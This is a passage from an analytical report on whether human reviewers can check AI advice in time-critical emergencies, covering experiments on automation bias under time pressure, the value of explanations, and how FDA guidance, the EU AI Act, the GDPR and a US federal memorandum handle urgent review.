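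In the second, larger experiment, 316 people solved puzzles for 20 minutes. Some saw a 60-second countdown for each puzzle, which turned red at zero but did not cut them off. Some saw the AI's advice straight away, while others had to give their own answer first and could then change it.

| | No AI | Advice first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per puzzle, no countdown | 86 seconds | 76 seconds | 79 seconds |
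| Time per puzzle, countdown | 44 seconds | 41 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accuracy, no countdown | 66% | 77% | 79% |
| Accuracy, countdown | 51% | 74% | 76% |
| Bad advice followed, no countdown | – | 41% | 36% |
| Bad advice followed, countdown | – | 59% | 44% |

"Bad advice" includes the inferior medicines as well as the wrong ones, and an inferior medicine earned half a point towards accuracy.

When the advice came first, the countdown raised the share of bad advice that people followed from 41% to 59%. Their accuracy hardly fell, because most of the advice was good. Accuracy fell 15 points among people without AI, so people under time pressure did better in this task with advice they trusted too much than with no advice.

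Making people answer before seeing the advice reduced their reliance on bad advice but added 14 seconds per puzzle. At these speeds, someone who saw the advice first would earn about 22 points in 20 minutes, and someone who answered first about 17. Showing the advice first is clearly better by this measure, but a wrong medicine and an untreated alien both score zero. In a hospital, the wrong treatment can be much worse than a delay.

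An earlier experiment with 159 people found no significant rise in reliance on bad advice under a countdown. Participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the countdown, and after one timed block they kept working fast even without it. If emergency staff behave the same way, the habit of working fast in the busiest hours could weaken their checks in quiet hours too.

Throughout the session, some participants followed bad advice much more than others. On hard puzzles with the countdown, these participants were right 55% of the time when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer first. The others gained little from answering first. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a service could use training exercises to identify who needs to answer first, and avoid delaying everyone else.

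Mastrianni and colleagues describe two other experiments with lay participants that fit the pattern. Rastogi and colleagues showed an AI prediction at the start, and people with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues showed the advice after people had given a first answer, and those with more time were more willing to accept it. More time reduced reliance on the AI in the first experiment and increased it in the second, but in both it made people more willing to move away from what came first, whether that was the AI's prediction or their own answer.

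### Pathologists against the clock

Medical experts also follow wrong advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a time limit.

The AI made the estimates more accurate on average. But in about 7% of the aided estimates, an expert who had been right without the AI switched to a wrong answer after seeing its wrong advice. The risk is higher when the AI is wrong, because the 7% is a share of all aided estimates, including those where the advice was good. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of other clinical tasks, in which wrong advice raised the likelihood of an incorrect judgement by 26%.

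The time limit did not make these switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), an earlier report on the experiment, reports 38 switches. The average error in these cases was 19.4 percentage points without a time limit and 27.8 with one. The experts' reliance on the advice rose from 0.58 to 0.65, on a scale where 0 means keeping one's own estimate and 1 means adopting the AI's.

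The researchers link the larger errors to this greater reliance, but it can explain only part of the difference. If an expert's first estimate was 30% and the AI's was 80%, a rise in reliance from 0.58 to 0.65 would move the expert's final answer by 3.5 percentage points. With only 38 cases, the rest of the difference could easily come from chance or from the particular images.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), another study of pathologists, found that experts tended to accept AI advice more readily when it was close to their own estimate. Under time pressure, this confirmation bias weakened and they relied more on the AI overall. This may be a further reason for concern, because the bias also makes people suspicious of very different answers, and hurried experts seem to lose some of that suspicion.

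In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, experts who were more experienced, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI. The researchers' review of other studies found mixed results on time pressure, including some studies in which people relied on automation less when time was short. The effect of time pressure probably depends on the task, especially on whether checking the advice is quicker than redoing the work.

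### Explanations and wrong advice

An explanation should help most when the advice is wrong, because it can expose a bad reason. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 trial in which clinicians used an AI model to help diagnose patients from written case descriptions. *An Exploratory Study*, a later paper on AI and medical images, reports that the clinicians' accuracy fell significantly when the researchers biased the model on factors such as age and obesity. Explanations did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy.

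An explanation exposes this kind of bias only if it shows the factor responsible and the reader realises that the factor should not count. For instance, highlighting part of a chest X-ray would not reveal that the patient's age had changed the result.

Other studies have found small or uncertain benefits. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding an image that highlighted the areas behind the prediction raised their accuracy to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant. In another study in the review, 118 people without medical expertise preferred explanations that showed how an image would have to change for the AI to reach a different answer. They found these easier to understand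 and trusted them more, though greater trust helps only if the AI is right.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a better result, but the researchers tested only correct advice. When the advice is always correct, anything that makes people follow it more often will improve their accuracy, including an explanation that would have misled them if the advice had been wrong.

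The alien puzzles are the closest to a test of explanations under time pressure. Every recommendation came with a short reason that participants could check against the list of symptoms. With a countdown, participants who saw the advice before answering still followed 59% of the bad advice, and those who gave their own answer before seeing it followed 44%. The reasons may have prevented some mistakes, but no condition left them out for comparison.

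### The seconds an explanation costs

A recommendation saves time because the reviewer doesn't have to work through the whole case. An explanation uses some of that time, because the reviewer has to read it, compare it with the patient and decide whether the reason is good enough. Skipping those steps saves time but removes the protection against bad advice, since an unread explanation can make advice look well founded when no one has checked it.

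At about four words a second, a 40-word explanation takes ten seconds to read, and dispatchers in Copenhagen needed only about 20 seconds after an alert to recognise an arrest. If failing to act on an arrest does 100 units of harm, ten more seconds of delay does about 1.7. Under the review condition given earlier, the explanation would have to cut the share of flagged arrests that dispatchers missed from 7% to about 5.4%, preventing nearly a quarter of those misses, just to make up for the delay. This estimate leaves out any benefit from spotting more false alerts.

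That is possible, but a five-word explanation would have a much lower bar to clear. The work on the trauma display suggests some forms that people can use within seconds:

- Abnormal findings, with colours to show whether each one is getting better or worse. The physicians who helped design the display asked for this.
- A notice of what is missing, such as an examination nobody has done yet. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest adding this because their display showed only the information that the team had already collected.
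- One reason that the reviewer can check immediately. "Blood pressure 60" is useful in this way because someone can look at the monitor or take the reading again.

The display should also fill in gradually as the facts arrive, so that reviewers don't have to absorb everything when they decide. Even a plain list of facts needs some scepticism, because software that chooses which facts to highlight can draw attention away from the right one. The trauma doctors, though, worried less about the information display than about the recommendations, and one called the display "pretty objective".

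Information about the model as a whole belongs in user training. When the researchers asked 19 physicians what a display should show, 17 wanted the recommended treatment and only three wanted details of the model's performance. Yet some participants in the later experiment distrusted the recommendations, or feared contradicting them, because they did not know how accurate the AI was. A short training session with examples of the AI's typical mistakes would address this without taking time during an emergency.

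### What a colleague can explain in a few words

*Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (Wilson, Roach and colleagues, 2026) describes a workplace where people already explain urgent decisions to each other in seconds. Two people in a control centre in Cwmbran, one of them a clinician, watch every emergency call in Wales. They send specialist critical care teams to about 15 of the nearly 2,000 calls a day. A researcher spent more than 50 hours there and also recorded 22 hours of work in detail.

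One staff member said they could ask a colleague the reason for a judgement, get a very short answer, and then challenge it without rewording the question. They imagined software would give long, disconnected justifications and misunderstand what they asked. Checking what the software had picked up might also mean letting it take over their screen in the middle of a call.

Colleagues can be brief with each other because they already know most of the same things. The researcher recorded an exchange about every two minutes. In one busy hour, 20 of the 24 exchanges about the overall situation were unrequested updates. The staff also keep facts in their heads or on paper that are not in any database, such as which team has an equipment problem or which hospital is short of capacity that day. If one of them decides against sending a team, briefly mentioning the equipment problem may be enough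 to explain the decision to a colleague.

Nobody in the study had used such a tool, so these were opinions about an imagined one. Today's AI models can give short answers if told to, so wordiness may be easier to fix. The missing local knowledge is harder to fix because staff would have to keep updating the software while handling calls.

The staff wanted help only at an earlier stage, when they decide which calls to open from a list of 100 to 250. The researchers propose showing a simple score beside each call. A score that is too high would waste only the few seconds it takes to open and close the call. But a score that is too low could keep a serious call from being opened, so the staff should still open some low-scoring calls as a check. An earlier feature for this stage let ambulance call-takers flag calls for the team, but they flagged so many wrong calls and missed so many right ones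 that the service removed it.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. These rules rely on a person to catch the algorithm's mistakes, although the evidence suggests that people often cannot. The rules then make a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. When the system does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to stop it.

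Some of the evidence above supports him. Participants in the trauma experiment saw a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions. They reached the right answer in only 36 of these, and in 29 of those 36 they had settled on it before seeing the recommendation. Mastrianni and colleagues, citing Green among others, make a related point about blame. If a hospital makes it risky to disagree with a recommendation, doctors lose some of their authority but remain fully responsible for the decision.

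The usual reply is that oversight works when reviewers have enough time, authority and training. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) lists training, time pressure and clear roles among the factors that affect how well people oversee AI, in addition to the four conditions from Sterz and colleagues. Two real cases also support this reply. Baltimore County's safety staff, who could see the picture and had the power to cancel the alarm, rejected a false gun alarm within two minutes, and Duke's nurses had time to review each flagged patient's chart.

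Both sides can be right about different systems. An agency can give reviewers authority and training in advance, but it cannot give them more time during a cardiac arrest. Green's argument is therefore strongest where review time is shortest. In those cases, an agency should not treat a reviewer as a safeguard without evidence that the reviewer catches mistakes.

Agencies could get that evidence by planting known errors in training exercises, as the experimenters did, and publishing the share that reviewers catch in the time they would have in a real emergency. Green wants agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it, so he and his critics could accept the same test.

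### From the laboratory to a real emergency

The laboratory tasks leave out much of what makes emergencies hard. The alien puzzles showed every relevant fact on the screen, and mistakes had no real consequences for anyone. The trauma cases were more realistic, with real medical histories and trained clinicians, but each participant worked alone at a computer, and all the hospitals were top-level trauma centres. The Welsh staff, by contrast, work 12-hour shifts and sometimes follow several calls at once.

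Stress may also affect people differently from a countdown. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which paramedics treated a cardiac patient under high stress. They still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their communication, memory of the case and overall performance got worse. This suggests that a check on an algorithm is more likely to work in an emergency if staff have practised it as a fixed step, such as asking about breathing again after every alert, than if it relies on remembering and weighing several details.

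The simulated AI was usually right, giving correct recommendations 75% of the time in the trauma study and the best answer 60% of the time in the puzzles, whereas most of Copenhagen's alerts were false. The experiments are therefore a better guide to automation bias in systems that advise on every case, such as triage software, than to alert fatigue in systems that detect rare events.

The main effects probably have the same direction in real emergencies, since both experts and lay people stayed close to what came first, but they probably differ in size. Even a test on real emergency calls can mislead if nobody acts on the results, as happened with Copenhagen's test on recorded calls. A simulation centre could get closer to real conditions by giving a whole team a long shift with mostly false alerts, a few true ones and some planted errors.

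## What the law requires when there is no time for review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, shares some of Ben Green's doubt about hurried reviewers. Software that advises clinicians can be exempt from the FDA's device rules if the clinicians can check the reasons for the advice, but not if they have no time to do so. The European Union requires human oversight of most software that sorts emergency calls or patients, although some approvals can come later in a crisis. A White House memorandum requires US federal agencies to provide oversight and appeals, but lets senior officials waive both.

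### Four criteria for medical software

In 2016, Congress took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the law's four criteria. Software escapes regulation only if it meets all of them:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory instruments, such as a heart tracing.
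2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results, diagnoses or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA recommends that makers address the fourth criterion by describing in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs, and how they developed and tested it. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient and any missing data. This advice applies to complex and proprietary software too.

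By that standard, the Copenhagen alert would fail, and TriageGO, which gives triage nurses its reasons within seconds, would do fairly well. But the FDA also considers whether the clinician has time to use an explanation. It holds that software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" cannot meet the fourth criterion. Triage nurses usually decide within a few minutes, so TriageGO probably would not be exempt even though it gives its reasons.

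The FDA adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations. The experiments on hurried review only partly support this, but the rule makes sense regardless, because a clinician with no time to read an explanation cannot review it.

### Did the 2026 guidance loosen the rule?

The FDA's 2022 guidance addressed urgency under the third criterion for exempting clinical decision support software. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes the condition that exempt software "is not intended to support time-critical decision-making." On 6 January 2026, the FDA dropped this condition and addressed time under the fourth criterion instead.

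Lawyers disagreed about the effect of the FDA's revised guidance. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without FDA review. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) concludes that the agency's overall approach to time-critical software has not changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) says the FDA's analysis of urgency now applies to both criteria.

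The guidance supports Covington's reading on urgent software. Software must meet all four criteria to avoid regulation, so moving an exclusion from one criterion to another changes the reason for regulating it but not the result. The January 6 version was confusing because it still excluded time-critical software under the third criterion in at least one place, as the National Law Review noted. The FDA deleted leftover references to time-critical decisions when it reissued the guidance on January 29.

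McDermott's description fits less urgent software better. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends a single option when only that option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This policy can cover software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble or advises on the care of long-term back pain. It does not cover software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours or advises on the care of back pain after an accident.

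The move could still matter in a dispute. The 2022 condition excluded time-critical software as a category, whereas the new text gives the reason that a clinician is "unlikely to have sufficient time" for the review. A company could try to disprove this for its own product by testing whether nurses can check the advice in the time they have. Another passage helps such a company a little by treating urgency as one of two factors to consider, along with the level of automation. The guidance is also not binding, and the statute's four criteria do not mention time. But the company would have to argue against the FDA's plain statement and several of its examples.

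### A sepsis alert under the FDA's rules

Most hospital sepsis alerts count as devices under one of the FDA's examples, which covers software that analyses a patient's medical information to detect a life-threatening condition, "such as stroke or sepsis," and alerts a health professional. Such software fails the third criterion, the fourth or both, because it gives a specific diagnosis or instruction and its alarm supports a time-critical decision.

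Adding an explanation would not change this. Giving the reviewer more time apparently would not change it either, because the FDA's example does not distinguish between an alert that leaves seconds for review and one that leaves hours. Covington points out that the FDA has not made clear when a decision is time-critical. The examples suggest the period can be as long as a day, since software that predicts an event within 24 hours remains a device. But software that estimates the risk of death within 90 days of a lung transplant can qualify for leniency.

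A sepsis model might also fail the first criterion. The FDA generally treats a single set of vital signs as medical information but repeated measurements as a pattern, and one of its examples of a pattern is hourly pulse and oxygen readings. A model that follows trends in these readings could therefore be a device even if it never sounded an alarm.

The rule is crude because it appears to cover both the simple three-sign alert from the SCREEN trial and Duke's unexplained neural network. But it is still better than accepting every vendor's assurance that nurses will have time to check.

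Device status does not guarantee good evidence. Many devices reach the American market after their makers show they are about as safe and effective as a device already on sale. For a sepsis alert, a maker might do this with accuracy figures from old records. But the Copenhagen trial showed that accurate alerts may hardly change what staff do. The device rules also give patients no right to learn that an alert appeared or to challenge a clinician's decision to ignore it.

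The exemption covers only advice to health professionals. The FDA says that software that makes recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device, although under its existing policies it does not enforce device requirements for some of these products. Device status depends on a product's intended purpose, so OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" also has a legal use. Covington lists consumer tools among the subjects that the new guidance does not address.

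### Which emergency software is high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, reserves its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. These include software that classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services, sets dispatch priorities or triages emergency patients. *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), stresses that the Act does not ban these systems.

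The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples. The Commission published the draft for consultation, so the final version may differ.

| Software | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Listens to a call for signs of a life-threatening emergency and assists the call-taker | Yes | It helps to classify the call |
| Transcribes a poor-quality call and picks out keywords | No | It does not evaluate or classify the call |
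| Ranks patients in an emergency department, without a clinical assessment | Yes | It sets priorities |
| Predicts how a wildfire will spread and triggers or clearly recommends a dispatch | Yes | It decides when or where to send help |
| Interprets flood or wildfire risk in advance, for analysts and a commander to confirm | Exempt | It only prepares for a later assessment |
| Monitors weather or seismic activity for signs of disaster | No | It has no link to dispatch |

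The first example closely matches Copenhagen's software. The software stays on the list even though the call-taker can make the final decision. Under the Commission's draft, a provider cannot exempt a system simply by requiring human involvement. The FDA likewise does not let a company avoid scrutiny by naming a reviewer.

The first two examples differ only slightly. Amann and colleagues proposed highlighting the words that most influenced Copenhagen's model. If a company sold only the highlighted transcript, without an alert, it could argue that the software just picks out keywords. The company would then have fewer legal duties, but highlighting "blue lips" would point the dispatcher to much the same conclusion as an alert. The final guidelines should cover this case.

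The last example probably puts earthquake alerts outside the high-risk rules. It is reasonable to exempt them from human approval, which would use up the warning time. The exemption is harder to justify for record-keeping and disclosure, which don't delay alerts, especially since the public waited more than two years for details of Google's failure in Turkey.

Gun detection could be a borderline case. The draft covers emergency-warning software only if its specific purpose is to decide when or where to send help. Baltimore County's safety staff were supposed to make that decision themselves, so a similar system in Europe might fall outside this part of the list.

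### Oversight, records and explanation under the AI Act

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

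Neither article sets a minimum review time. Article 14 only requires that oversight suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. A dispatch centre could give its staff training, authority and a button to dismiss an alert, yet leave them only seconds to judge it. When time is this short, the FDA does not rely on the reviewer, but the AI Act still requires one. As further safeguards, the Act requires providers to manage risks and achieve suitable accuracy.

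The rules on records are more useful in a short emergency because they do not slow anyone down. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and the organisations using them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. But a legal dispute can last much longer. In Seattle, the lawsuit over Pamela Hogan's death ended more than four years after her 911 call. A service that deleted its logs after six months could destroy the record of an alert before a family knew they needed it.

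An organisation that uses a system on the Act's list to make or assist decisions about people must tell them so. They also have the right under Article 86 to ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

This right is poorly suited to some of the worst failures. It covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a system. If a dispatcher overlooks an alert, the service could argue that the output played no part in the decision. If the software misses the arrest, there is no alert to explain. A court might read the article more broadly, since the absence of an alert is also a result of the software's analysis.

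Patients on a hospital ward may have even less protection. A sepsis alert is more likely to count as high-risk because it is a medical device than because it is on the Act's list, and Article 86 refers only to the list. Triage software can qualify on both grounds, so it is unclear whether patients assessed with it can rely on Article 86.

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems on the list must comply from 2 December 2027 (*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS), and systems embedded in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028 (both dates are in Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*). The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit some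 of the Act's duties where product law already provides equal protection.

A system already in use when the rules start to apply generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Copenhagen's software, in use since 2020, could therefore run for about ten years before the Act's full duties applied to it.

### The right to contest an automated decision

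Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions under a contract, with the person's explicit consent, or under a law that contains suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on health data.

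In the EU, an automatic quarantine order like Israel's would fall under this article. The government would need a law with safeguards, but the article does not specify the safeguards or set a deadline for deciding appeals.

The law is less clear when a person makes the final decision. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, Article 22 would probably give Copenhagen's callers little protection, because the dispatchers did not rely heavily on the alerts. Callers would have a stronger claim if dispatchers obeyed every alert, a policy that the earlier calculation partly supports.

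In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had actually used her data to reach the result. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but the company did not have to hand over its algorithm. It could, for example, explain how different personal data would have changed the outcome. If it claimed a trade secret, a court or data-protection authority would have to see the information and weigh the company's interest against the customer's.

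This kind of explanation would suit an emergency call. A service could rerun the model on the transcript with the words "he is breathing" removed and tell the family whether an alert would have appeared. It would not have to understand every step of the model to do this. The ruling also makes it harder for a company to refuse any explanation on the grounds that its algorithm is proprietary.

The right doesn't help during the emergency, because an organisation normally has a month to answer. The person who held it may also have died. The GDPR leaves data about dead people to national law, so relatives' rights vary by country. Denmark extends data protection for ten years after death, but a family elsewhere may have to rely on medical-records law or a lawsuit.

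### Acting first and asking within 24 hours

Article 5 of the AI Act bans police from using live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted child or preventing an imminent threat to life. A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. Police then normally need advance approval from a court or an independent authority, though the Act allows this review to be postponed, but not skipped, when there is no time for it.

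In a justified emergency, police can start scanning faces without authorisation but must apply for it within 24 hours. If they start at a railway station at 6 pm to find a kidnapped child, they must apply by 6 pm the next day. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.

Article 5 has one advantage over Israel's quarantine appeals, which the people affected had to start themselves. It requires the police to request a review, so the review takes place even if the people whose faces were scanned don't know about it.

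The 24-hour deadline applies only to the application, so the authority's answer may come later. The authority also reviews whether the search was justified, which is different from checking whether the software matched the right person. If officers have already stopped someone by mistake, deleting the result does not undo the stop and may remove evidence the person needs for a complaint. The Act does forbid decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on a match. A sensible national law would also let a wrongly stopped person obtain the evidence before the police delete it.

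The Act has a separate exception for new high-risk systems, including emergency software. Providers must normally complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that a system meets the requirements. The European Commission's *Recital 130* justifies the exception on the grounds that rapid access to new technology may be crucial for people's health and safety. Under Article 46, a national authority can allow a system into use for a limited period while the assessment continues, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements.

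If there is a specific and imminent threat to life, police or civil protection authorities can start using the system before they have this permission. They must request it "without undue delay" during or after the use, but there is no 24-hour limit. If it is refused, they must stop using the system and discard its results. For medical devices, the exceptions in their own legislation apply.

The exception probably changes less than it seems. For most systems on the list, including software for emergency calls, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves. An authority that allows early use therefore postpones a self-assessment, while the duties on oversight and records still apply. The greater danger is that staff will receive an unfamiliar system during a disaster, when nobody has time to train them.

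### The US memorandum for federal agencies

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) sets out how federal agencies should manage their own AI. It covers Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, for example, but not Seattle's fire department or Baltimore County's schools.

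The strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when used for safety-critical functions of emergency services, patient diagnosis and risk assessment, or weapon detection by law enforcement. As in the EU, adding a human reviewer does not by itself remove a system from the category. Software that follows only rules written by people does not count as AI, so a ventilator points table would not be covered.

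Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and train its operators. Two other duties matter most in emergencies:

- Agencies must provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm.
- People affected by a decision must have "timely human review" and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.

A footnote addresses urgent cases, using the example of an automatic safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm, where human approval would not be practicable. The agency must still decide what oversight and accountability are appropriate. This is sensible, because the agency remains responsible for the consequences even when nobody can approve the action in advance.

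An agency can also waive a duty if its chief AI officer first assesses the particular system and its context and concludes in writing that complying would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver each year, report it to the budget office within 30 days and, where the law allows, publish a summary with reasons. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances," according to the National Law Review.

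Agencies have easier ways to avoid the duties than getting a waiver. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, although people should be able to opt out when possible. An agency can also decide that an output is not a "principal basis" for a decision, but officials would have to explain why in writing. A hospital could argue that a sepsis alert is not a principal basis because it only prompts a nurse to look at the patient.

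Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the AI. FedScoop, a news site, asked 28 agencies about their progress and reported that a few seemed to have missed the deadline, while others had reclassified some uses. Veterans Affairs was among those that had met the requirements. Reclassification can be legitimate, because an agency may have labelled a harmless tool too cautiously at first.

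The memorandum is weakest on enforcement. It creates no rights for the public, so a patient cannot rely on it to demand the appeal it describes. The budget office can press an agency to comply, but the patient would need another legal basis to sue.

### Three legal answers to urgency

More testing beforehand is the only one of the three answers that can prevent harm when there are only seconds for review. The FDA relies on it for sepsis alerts. It protects patients on average, but not someone whose case the tests did not represent. It also depends on retesting after every change, as the loss of a safeguard from Japan's earthquake software shows.

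The rule for police face recognition allows action first and requires review soon afterwards. Later review works best when most of the harm is still reversible, so it protects people in quarantine much better than patients in cardiac arrest. Its effectiveness also depends on who must start the review. If the affected person must do so, people who do not know that software was involved have no protection.

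A federal agency can waive the duty, but should do so only when the duty would cause more harm than it prevents. Requiring a person's approval before an automatic shut-off valve closes would be an example, but the memorandum's footnote already covers that case without a waiver. Lack of time is a much weaker reason to waive monitoring or appeals, because they take place after the emergency. A waiver can also remain in force for years, even when the urgency that justified it lasts only seconds each time.

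People affected by a waived duty have little protection beyond the published summary. Callers in Seattle lacked even that, because the fire department skipped the review under the city's surveillance ordinance without publishing its reasons. If an agency had to name the exact step it had no time for, it would be easier to see which duties it could still carry out.
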